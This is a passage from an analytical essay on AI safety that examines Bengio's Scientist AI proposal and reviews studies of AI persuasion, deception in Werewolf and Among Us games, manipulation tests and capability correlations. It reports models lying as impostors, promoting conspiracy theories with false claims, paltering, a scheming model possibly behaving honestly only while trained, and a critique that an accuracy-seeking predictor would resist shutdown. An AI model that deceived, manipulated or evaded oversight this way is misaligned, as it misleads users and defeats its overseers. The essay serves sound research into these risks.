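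Bengio and his coauthors offer this as an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. Without independence, the number could be completely different. Suppose one predictor in a hundred fails to recognize that flattery can harm a vulnerable person. That failure could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and the share of dangerous predictors would then be about 1 in 100. Bengio and his coauthors acknowledge this possibility in general terms in the appendix, where they note that dangerous predictors can become much less rare if harmful errors line up with the ways in which networks in a band most easily vary. Whether R is tiny therefore depends on how a network's errors are correlated, which they do not measure.

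Rarity alone would not keep training from finding dangerous predictors, as Go shows. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) estimated that someone choosing moves at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding a good one each turn, and about a 10^−200 chance of playing 100 good moves in a row. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless learned to find such moves, because its training used the result of every game. The Scientist AI's training is supposed to provide no such signal for harm. Dangerous predictors could become more common only if danger happened to correlate with something that training does measure, such as accuracy or consistency. Bengio and his coauthors expect any such correlation to be weak, which would keep C small, but they assume this without proving it.

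Neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not confirm the claim. Sampling random networks also reveals little about the bands that well-trained predictors occupy, because random networks are almost never accurate. The paper suggests borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics.

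Even if both numbers are small, the theorem measures danger by the posterior's estimates, which can differ from what would actually happen. If the data contain too little about some hazard, even a perfect Bayesian predictor will underrate it. A guardrail that checks answers one at a time may also approve many answers that are harmless individually but harmful together. The paper therefore has to assume that the ideal predictor would be safe behind its guardrail over the whole period of use.

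### What remains unbuilt and untested

The paper lists requirements for marking text but gives no finished algorithm for doing it. Its accuracy results hold only in the limit, with enough data and computing power. The paper also leaves out honest mistakes, misuse by people, hostile queries, groups of interacting predictors, and agents built on top of the predictor. The guarantee applies only to a predictor trained from scratch, because an existing language model may already have goals.

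The paper contains no experiments, but Bengio described to 80,000 Hours two kinds that LawZero could run. It could train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It could also continue training a large existing model by the new method and test whether the model deceives less without losing ability. The team had already had trouble measuring ability, because most of the open models it tried did worse on benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them to the benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell whether the new method itself reduces ability.

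In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no test of the Scientist AI. This is weak evidence that none existed, since the page also omitted the formal paper. It did list a related experiment, in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence. The models could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers commonly use during training. A model might therefore be able to tell when it is being trained. That would be a problem for the cheaper route of retraining an existing model, because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly during training and stop afterward.

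### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that a very capable predictor would remain free of goals. A system that persistently pursues accuracy has reasons to acquire more computing power and avoid being shut down, like a system with any other goal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* predicts that the design will fall into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and his coauthors reply that training rewards the predictor only for fitting data it already has, never for future accuracy. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan. A predictor that was secretly scheming would have to give wrong answers in a coordinated pattern, which training penalizes. The reply is convincing about what training directly rewards, but whether a schemer could arise by accident is again the question of C and R.

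According to the same critique, it is philosophically difficult to see how an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. This is less of a problem for the 2026 version, in which the predictor treats its own published answers as events with effects.

A network may also contain information that it never reports. Researchers call the problem of extracting it "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, and Bengio concedes that his design solves it only in part. In his talk, he argued that with enough data and computing power, such a predictor may fail to report information it has but will not state a falsehood with high confidence. That may be sufficient for a guardrail, which can block any action whose safety is in doubt, but it is less useful to the minister. If a predictor gave an even chance of accidental war while its network contained good evidence that war was coming, it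 would meet Bengio's standard and still leave her unprepared. When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio said that the system's internal statements might drift from their ordinary meanings.

Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools. Bengio answers that a good predictor can estimate how informative an experiment would be, so a scaffold could use it to choose experiments and check them for harm before anyone ran them. Wiblin objected that a year or two earlier, language models had been very knowledgeable but had struggled to navigate a web page, and had needed a lot of extra training to become useful at such tasks. Bengio proposes training the predictor on records of what happened when other agents acted. He expects it to be more capable than ordinary models because it reasons in a more structured way, but only experiments can settle whether it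 would be. Wiblin was skeptical, since companies would presumably have invested in a method that gave them better models. Bengio replied that they were too absorbed in short-term competition to consider a different approach, and that he had not yet published the mathematics.

Wiblin also mentioned the criticism that such an oracle is too easy to turn into an agent, by asking it which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agrees that this works and plans to do it himself. His agent would ask the oracle how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He would train the part that chooses actions together with the part that checks them, so that the first does not learn to exploit the second's mistakes. But these safeguards protect people only from agents built by LawZero or a similarly careful developer. Anyone with unrestricted access to the oracle could leave out the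 safety goal.

### The power that remains with the user

If its assumptions hold, the Scientist AI separates forecasting from agency inside the model. It changes the tendency to choose answers for their effects but leaves the ability to understand scheming intact, because the predictor has to model other people's plans and deceptions to forecast what they will do. The minister could trust that its forecasts were not an attempt to manipulate her, whatever she meant to do with them.

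LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the formal paper, presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. That may be true of danger from hidden goals, since a predictor close to the honest target has little room for deception. It isn't true of misuse, because a more accurate forecast about the fourth offer would be more helpful to a minister who planned an invasion.

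A guardrail might stop her, but whoever runs the system decides what counts as harm, and that could be her own ministry. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions may suffice. Users could ask only in the factual form, and they could not ask about the behavior of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Taken literally, the second restriction would also rule out asking how a rival government will respond to an offer. That would stop the minister who wants war, but it would also keep the minister who wants peace from getting the warning about the second offer.

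Bengio does not claim to have solved this problem. He told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than humans losing control of AI, because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. To prevent a seizure of power, he wants a treaty in which countries agree not to use advanced AI to dominate one another.

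## Predicting people, persuading them and manipulating them

To forecast how the rival government will respond to an offer, the minister's system needs a model of what that government's leaders believe, want and will do next. Researchers call the ability to reason about other people's mental states "theory of mind". *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by language models, lists theory of mind among the abilities that could make these models persuasive. The review also reports that models have had partial but growing success on theory of mind tests.

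Liars need to predict people, and so do those trying to catch them, as in the game Werewolf. A few players are secretly wolves, who choose a victim each night, and every day the whole group votes on whom to eliminate. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a benchmark in which language models play each other, describes a game in which nobody died on the first night. A model playing a wolf then asked the group why the wolves had attacked a certain quiet player. Only the wolves and the Witch, a villager who can save a victim with a potion, could have known about the attack, and the intended victim pointed this out. The wolf replied that it was the Witch, having reasoned privately that the real Witch would probably stay silent to protect herself. The claim kept it in the game for a while, but the Witch eventually poisoned it.

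The wolf made a mistake because it lost track of what the other players knew. The victim caught the mistake by working out who could have known. The bluff depended on a prediction about the Witch.

Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They define deception as manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. But they doubt that the line is always sharp, because a speaker can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. For example, the minister's envoy could mislead the rival without saying anything false, by listing three treaties her country kept and leaving out the two it broke.

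### Recognizing a trick and performing it

Suppose the rival sends the minister a friendly letter proposing joint border patrols. A system that took every message at face value would forecast peace. To warn her that the letter may be a trick, a system has to be able to model manipulation, which here means considering what the rival would gain by making her feel safe and how she is likely to react.

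Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposes building AI that could flag dishonest tactics in a conversation, or point out arguments that persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true. One method, suggested by the researcher Tom Davidson, is to train AI systems to manipulate people, study the techniques they use, and learn to detect them. This would create a skilled manipulator. That may be unnecessary if a system can recognize a tactic without being able to carry it out well, as a bank clerk can often spot a forged signature that she couldn't have produced herself.

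Researchers can test this with hidden-role games, which let them score the same model as a deceiver and as a detector. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of a text version of the video game of that name. Each game has five crewmates, who try to finish their tasks, and two impostors, who try to kill the crewmates without being caught. After a killing, the players discuss it and vote on whom to eject. The researchers gave each model two Elo ratings, one for its results as an impostor and one as a crewmate.

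Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but their detection ratings were similar to those of smaller and simpler models. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger model did better as an impostor and the smaller one as a crewmate.

These results suggest that a model can detect deception as well as its peers do without being good at deceiving, and that whatever made the reasoning models better deceivers did little to help them catch other deceivers. But the crewmate rating is a crude measure of detection. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks, and each is one of five on the team, while an impostor is one of two. A model that was unusually good at spotting lies might therefore have only a slightly higher crewmate rating.

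The models may also have had similar detection ratings because they were all bad at detecting deception. In *WOLF*, a benchmark based on the game Werewolf (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models judged whether other players' statements were deceptive with an overall accuracy of 52 percent. This figure is weak evidence, because the speakers themselves decided which statements counted as deceptive and some of the paper's totals contradict each other. Still, no experiment of this kind has produced a model that is excellent at detecting deception but poor at deceiving, as a safe advisor would have to be.

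An AI advisor may be able to detect deception without being skilled at deceiving. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes models that noticed when a Werewolf player's public claims didn't match that player's votes. Checking for inconsistencies takes memory and logic, but no practice at lying. It works less well against a trick that leaves no inconsistency. To anticipate that kind of trick, the advisor has to think of it first, and an advisor that can invent new deceptions has much of what a deceiver needs.

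A model that tries to deceive may not do it well. In *Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a similar murder game, and the more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. The advantage seemed to come from arguing more persuasively in the discussions, since the models' other actions didn't explain it. In the 1,100 games of *Among Us* studied in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), impostors mostly gave vague or evasive answers and seldom lied outright. They did this more when other players pressured them, but it rarely helped them win.

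### From predicting a reaction to choosing a message

The search loop that turns a predictor into a planner can also choose what to say to someone. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it to pick a language model's replies. They trained a version of GPT-4o to predict changes in belief from a conversation so far, using 56,283 political conversations between people and GPT-4o and records of how far each person's opinion had moved. At each turn, a second model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one the predictor rated most persuasive.

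On two open models from Meta, selecting replies this way increased the average shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference, so in this experiment forecasting people's reactions helped more than copying successful persuaders. Selection raised the shift from about 6 points to about 9 for the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain averaged only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference.

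They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That holds for the model that writes the replies, but the predictor that chose among them was a version of GPT-4o. Someone with only a laptop would also need a small model that could predict people's reactions, and the experiment didn't test one.

Data on human reactions may become cheaper to collect. Jones and Bergen suggest that language models could simulate different groups of voters and serve as a focus group for testing messages. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which language models' judgments of an argument's persuasiveness agreed fairly well with people's. If models are good enough substitutes for people, a campaign could test thousands of messages before showing one to a voter.

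The minister could use the same predictor defensively. If it predicted that the third paragraph of the rival's letter was likely to move her opinion by eight points, she could read that paragraph with more care. But the predictor estimates only how much a message will move her, not whether it persuades her because it's true.

### What made the models persuasive

Message selection was one part of a larger project by Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The experiments covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of two to ten turns with a model that tried to change their view, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final agreement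 between these participants and a control group.

Conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

The researchers compared several ways of making models more persuasive and used an AI system with web access to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The AI system's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The table shows changes in percentage points.

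| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power, with the same post-training | +1.8 | Higher |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Selecting replies by predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| Prompting the model to argue with facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for the newer GPT-4o |

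Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers post-trained them all the same way, but size made no clear difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The newer of two GPT-4o versions moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, which are both thought to be much larger. It beat the older version by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the versions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was trying to make the model more persuasive.

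Personalization had surprisingly little effect on persuasion. Giving a model information about the participant, such as their political views and the reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. The prompt to use facts and evidence worked better than seven others, including one to appeal to the listener's moral values and one to tell stories. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim.

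If targeted training matters more than scale, developers can at least partly separate persuasion from general capability during training. They could keep making models more capable without optimizing them to change people's minds. Those models would still become somewhat more persuasive, because scale helps too, but less than they would with targeted training. However, limits on computing power wouldn't stop anyone from training a smaller model to persuade.

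The results also weaken the case for a link between understanding people and persuading them. If persuasion depended mostly on understanding the listener, information about the listener should have helped the models more. The models seem to have persuaded people mainly by knowing a lot and saying it quickly.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for doing well, but the AI systems still moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. After the coaching, the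 AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, with about 50 words per message and a delay of a minute and a half. The limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell almost twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

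This creates a different problem for separating judgment from power. The minister wants an advisor that can quickly find and explain dozens of relevant facts, but that same ability made these systems persuasive. Developers could limit how much a model writes, but she would then learn less from it.

The AI was also better than people at changing behavior. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Five to ten months after the political conversations, however, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. All the participants had agreed to take part in paid studies, and voters may give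 a chatbot less attention.

### Does truth have an advantage?

In the Forethought essay, Finnveden calls the ratio of honest persuasion to persuasion of any kind "asymmetric persuasion". If the ratio is high, better persuaders would tend to make people's beliefs more accurate. He cites one early piece of evidence for an asymmetry, a safety test called "web of lies", in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths than of falsehoods.

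In the political experiments, people were bad at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

False claims didn't clearly make AI more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction increased the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign that inaccurate claims were more persuasive once they accounted for the total number of claims. Being truthful may therefore not make a persuader less effective, as long as it can make just as many claims.

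*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of asymmetric persuasion. The researchers asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then discussed it with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. 91 percent of the theories were rated false in fact-checks, so arguing against them usually meant arguing for the truth. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

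| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

Dividing the fall by the rise gives a rough version of Finnveden's ratio. It was 0.9 for the model without safeguards and 1.1 for the standard one, so truth had no clear advantage on average. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the ratio rose to 2.4.

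Part of that improvement came from the model failing to promote a conspiracy theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts, and belief fell by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, it still had nearly two thirds of the standard model's effect.

A system limited to true statements could still help the minister spread her false rumor by selecting statements that suggest a false conclusion, which researchers call "paltering". Fact-checking each statement would not reveal the deception. For example, the system might tell the rival that its main ally has just withdrawn two brigades from the region, without mentioning that the ally rotates its troops every spring.

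Arguments for the truth had more effect by some other measures. In the experiment without safeguards, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. In a fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. Models that argued for the theory increased that proportion by 9 points at most, and the increase could have been due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

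People also changed their minds when they heard a reply. After the standard model had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief dropped by 15 points, to slightly below its level before the first conversation. The correction had an advantage, because participants knew which side the researchers considered wrong.

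Debate experiments come closer to one. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. This result may differ from that of the conspiracy experiments because a debater who makes a false claim has an opponent with a reason to expose it, while a person alone with a chatbot has no such help. Whether more persuasive AI leads people toward the truth may therefore depend less on the AI than on whether an equally capable opponent is there to answer it.

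For the minister, that would mean consulting two systems that argue against each other. This would help her judge the rival's letter, but it would not help the rival's voters if she sent them a single persuasive chatbot.

### Manipulation tests and general capability

Most of these experiments measured persuasion of any kind. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tried to measure manipulation separately. The Google DeepMind team tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements after talking to the model or reading a set of cards.

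In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive anyone. In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30 percent of its replies in the first version and 9 percent in the second.

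The extra manipulation often made no difference. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, and neither was clearly more effective than the other. The manipulative version did better on some measures for investments and health. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, while casting doubt on the participant's surroundings and speaking ill of other groups were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the results, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. Even so, counting a model's manipulative tactics is a poor way to measure its influence.

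Akbulut and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether more capable models manipulate better. Results from the other experiments are mixed. In *Among Us*, the reasoning models were the best deceivers. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in Werewolf, chess and poker. This suggests that skill at social deception rises with general strategic skill, but the evidence is weak because it comes from two models by one company in three games. In Foaster's Werewolf games, GPT-5 led overall, while the models behind it had different strengths as wolves and as villagers. In the political experiments, larger models were more persuasive only when post-training was the same.

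Comparing models is also difficult because a persuasion test measures a model's willingness to persuade as well as its ability. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four leading models permission to invent evidence for conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in 88 to 97 percent of conversations, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried in only 21 percent. It usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

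GPT-5.2 scored lowest of the four models at manipulation, but it changed people's minds when it was instructed to argue against a theory instead of for it. Its low score reflects a disposition not to mislead, and is little evidence of what it could do if someone trained that disposition away.

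## Whether judgment and power rise together across models

The persuasion experiments compared a few models at a time, and some models scored low because they refused. To find out whether judgment and power rise together across many models, researchers test dozens of them and compute a general capability score for each. They can then check whether models with higher capability scores also score higher on, for example, a test of moral knowledge.

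### How to measure general capability

Suppose the minister's staff give four AI systems a science quiz and a coding test. They also test the systems on forecasting and on writing deceptive offers (the numbers are invented):

| System | Science | Coding | Capability score | Forecasting | Deceptive offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.84 | 55 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.13 | 52 | 62 |
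| C | 70 | 30 | 0.13 | 60 | 48 |
| D | 80 | 50 | 1.84 | 71 | 15 |

The science and coding scores have different averages and spreads, so the staff first standardize each score by subtracting the test's average and dividing by the test's standard deviation. System A's 40 in science becomes −1.26, and its 20 in coding becomes −1.34. The staff then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the standardized scores that varies most across systems, using weights whose squares add up to 1. With two positively correlated tests, the weights are always equal, so the staff add the two standardized scores and divide by √2. System A gets (−1.26 − 1.34)/√2 = −1.84.

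This one score accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in the science and coding results. With dozens of tests, a computer has to find the weights, but the percentage means the same thing. If a single score accounts for most of the variation, systems that do better on one test mostly do better on the others.

The staff can now compare any other test with the capability score by ranking the systems on both. For four systems, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The systems rank in the same order on forecasting as on capability, except that A and B trade places, so the correlation is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The correlation between deceptive offers and capability is −0.4.

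System D might have scored only 15 on deception because it refused most of the requests. If it would have scored 80 by trying, the correlation for deception using that score would also be 0.8. The staff could therefore be wrong to conclude that more capable systems are better at forecasting but worse at deception.

### Moral knowledge and dangerous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this method on 26 chat models, from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to models more than a hundred times larger. They wanted to find out which safety tests mostly measure capability, since a company could use such a test to present a more powerful model as a safer one. Their capability score was based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, language and mathematics, and captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the models' results on them.

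They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. They report correlations as percentages, so 100 percent means a test ranks the models in the same order as the capability score.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harming others in text adventure games | −49.9% |
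| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

More capable models scored higher on tests of knowledge about ordinary morality, which is one kind of judgment, and about biological weapons, which is one kind of power. If both tests covered the same models, these correlations with capability imply a correlation of at least 0.44 between the two sets of scores. It would be about 0.72 if general capability were the only thing they had in common.

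The MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy tests measure dispositions. The more capable models knew more about morality, but they more often told users what they wanted to hear and did more harm in the games. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of moral behavior may not. They warn against assuming this about any particular test without measuring it.

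### What the second dimension contains

These models are now old, but analyses of newer ones have also found a single dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculated a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, only a little below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

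If benchmarks could measure judgment separately from power, the difference might appear as a second dimension in models' scores, beyond general capability. The second dimensions researchers have found mostly reflect other differences. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one on which models score high if they are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This dimension is barely distinguishable from noise, but it fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

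*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analyzed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variation. The second accounted for 7 percent and separated school arithmetic and short programming tasks from competition mathematics and graduate-level science. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92 percent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models that reason at length. Abilities might be starting to vary more independently, but the later group contained only four models.

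A larger analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), found less separation across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, four of which cover paid professional work or agentic tasks. The first component accounted for 79.4 percent of the variation, and only one factor met the rule he had chosen in advance. The four work-related benchmarks formed a separate group only when he extracted more factors than the rule allowed.

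Zhu also tried to predict each work-related score from the other benchmarks. A model's average on those benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the scores, and three factors together accounted for 81 percent. The improvement was small and reversed under some statistical methods, but it suggests that a single number leaves out some relevant information.

The number of dimensions also depends on the rule for counting them. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found a set of narrower skills instead of one general factor. Zhu puts the number at eight, based on 60 models tested on 44 benchmarks.

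Of these dimensions, skill at agentic tasks is closest to power, because it helps people achieve whatever goals they have. If Epoch AI's second dimension is real, developers can improve agentic skill without improving mathematics to the same degree, but mathematics is a poor stand-in for good judgment. Factor analysis can only find dimensions that its tests measure. These benchmarks mainly cover knowledge, reasoning, code and practical tasks, so the analysis could miss a division between moral judgment and manipulation.

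### The part of forecasting that doesn't follow capability

Forecasting skill can be divided more precisely. The bank forecasts were scored by squared error, also called the Brier score. Ren and colleagues calculated this score for chat models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. A direct measure of calibration error had only a 20.1 percent correlation with accuracy. The gap between the two correlations has a mathematical explanation, which applies both to exams and to forecasting tournaments, where the answers aren't yet known.

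Group a forecaster's predictions by the stated probability c, and let p(c) be the share of events in each group that happened. Averaged over all the predictions,

Brier score = average of (p(c) − c)² + average of p(c)(1 − p(c))

The first term measures miscalibration. It is zero if events given a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. The second term, called refinement, is small if the forecaster can sort events into groups where nearly all or nearly none happen.

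Suppose that half of 100 past border negotiations ended in a treaty, and three systems try to predict which ones:

| Forecasts | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% for one half, 10% for the other, both correct on average | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| The same two halves, but 99% and 1% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

The system that always answers 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but gives the minister no information about any particular negotiation. The system that answers 99 or 1 percent is badly overconfident, since it is wrong ten times as often as its probabilities imply, but its Brier score is far better. Most of the difference between the scores comes from refinement, which requires knowledge of diplomacy. So when researchers compare models by Brier score, they are mostly measuring accuracy.

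Calibration is therefore the part of forecasting that developers can most easily change by itself. They could correct the overconfident system with a line of code that replaces 99 with 90 and 1 with 10, without teaching it anything about negotiations. Training can affect calibration too. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5 percent higher on average in chat models than in base models, which have not had the training that turns them into chatbots.

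Better calibration helps judgment somewhat more than scheming. A search loop that picks the action with the best chance of success would make the same choice from the overconfident forecasts as from the corrected ones, because the correction doesn't change their order. But someone deciding whether to take a risk needs accurate probabilities. If the real chance of war is 10 percent, a minister who is told it is 1 percent may accept an offer she should refuse. Calibration would also help a minister planning an invasion, since she has to weigh risks too. Refinement, the part of forecasting that closely follows capability, is useful for any goal.

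### Does moral reasoning follow capability?

*MoReBench* (2025), by Chiu, Lee and colleagues, tests reasoning about moral dilemmas, which is harder than recognizing an everyday moral consideration. Each of its 1,000 scenarios has more than one defensible answer. In one, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases, such as identifying who would be affected or explaining how conflicting considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important), and a language model judges whether a piece of reasoning meets it.

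Chiu and colleagues used 500 of the scenarios to test 14 reasoning models, and graded the reasoning that the models wrote before their final answers. They compared the results with the models' results on four other benchmarks, which cover user preferences, difficult expert questions, mathematics and coding. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, which they consider negligible. If they are right, moral reasoning can be measured separately from the abilities that companies usually compete on.

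Fourteen models are too few to establish this. For a correlation of 0.2 among 14 models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.37 to 0.66. The upper end is almost as high as the typical correlation Epoch AI found between benchmarks from different categories. All 14 were also fairly recent reasoning models, and a narrow range of capability tends to hide a correlation that would be visible across a wider one.

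*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested whether eight measures of language ability predicted how advanced 13 models' moral reasoning was on a scale from developmental psychology. None did so reliably. This result has a similar weakness, because with so many measures and so few models, the analysis could easily have missed a real relationship.

MoReBench scores also depend on how much a model writes. In all five model families with several sizes, a small or medium-sized model scored higher than the largest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning internally, while smaller ones write out more steps and so meet more criteria. They therefore also divided each model's average score by the average length of its reasoning to get a corrected score per 1,000 characters. On this score, the largest model came first in four of the five families.

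The correction for length is severe. A 2,000-character piece of reasoning that scores 60 points drops to 30, while a 500-character piece that scores 20 rises to 40. The correlations with other benchmarks remained negligible after the correction, but neither the original nor the corrected score clearly separates the quality of reasoning from its length.

For closed models, such as those from OpenAI, the judge usually saw a generated summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 32 percent of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations, compared with 69 percent for an open version of Qwen. Part of that gap may come from how Google summarizes its models' reasoning.

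*MoReBench* is inconsistent about some of its results. The text reports that models met an average of 41.5 percent of the logical reasoning criteria, but the 14 scores in the table average 47.9 percent. Logical reasoning is the models' weakest area by either figure, though in the table it is only 2.2 points below the next weakest. The abstract states that scaling laws and existing benchmarks "fail to predict" moral reasoning. On the paper's ICLR 2026 conference page, the words "fail to" are in parentheses, which leaves it unclear whether the benchmarks predict moral reasoning.

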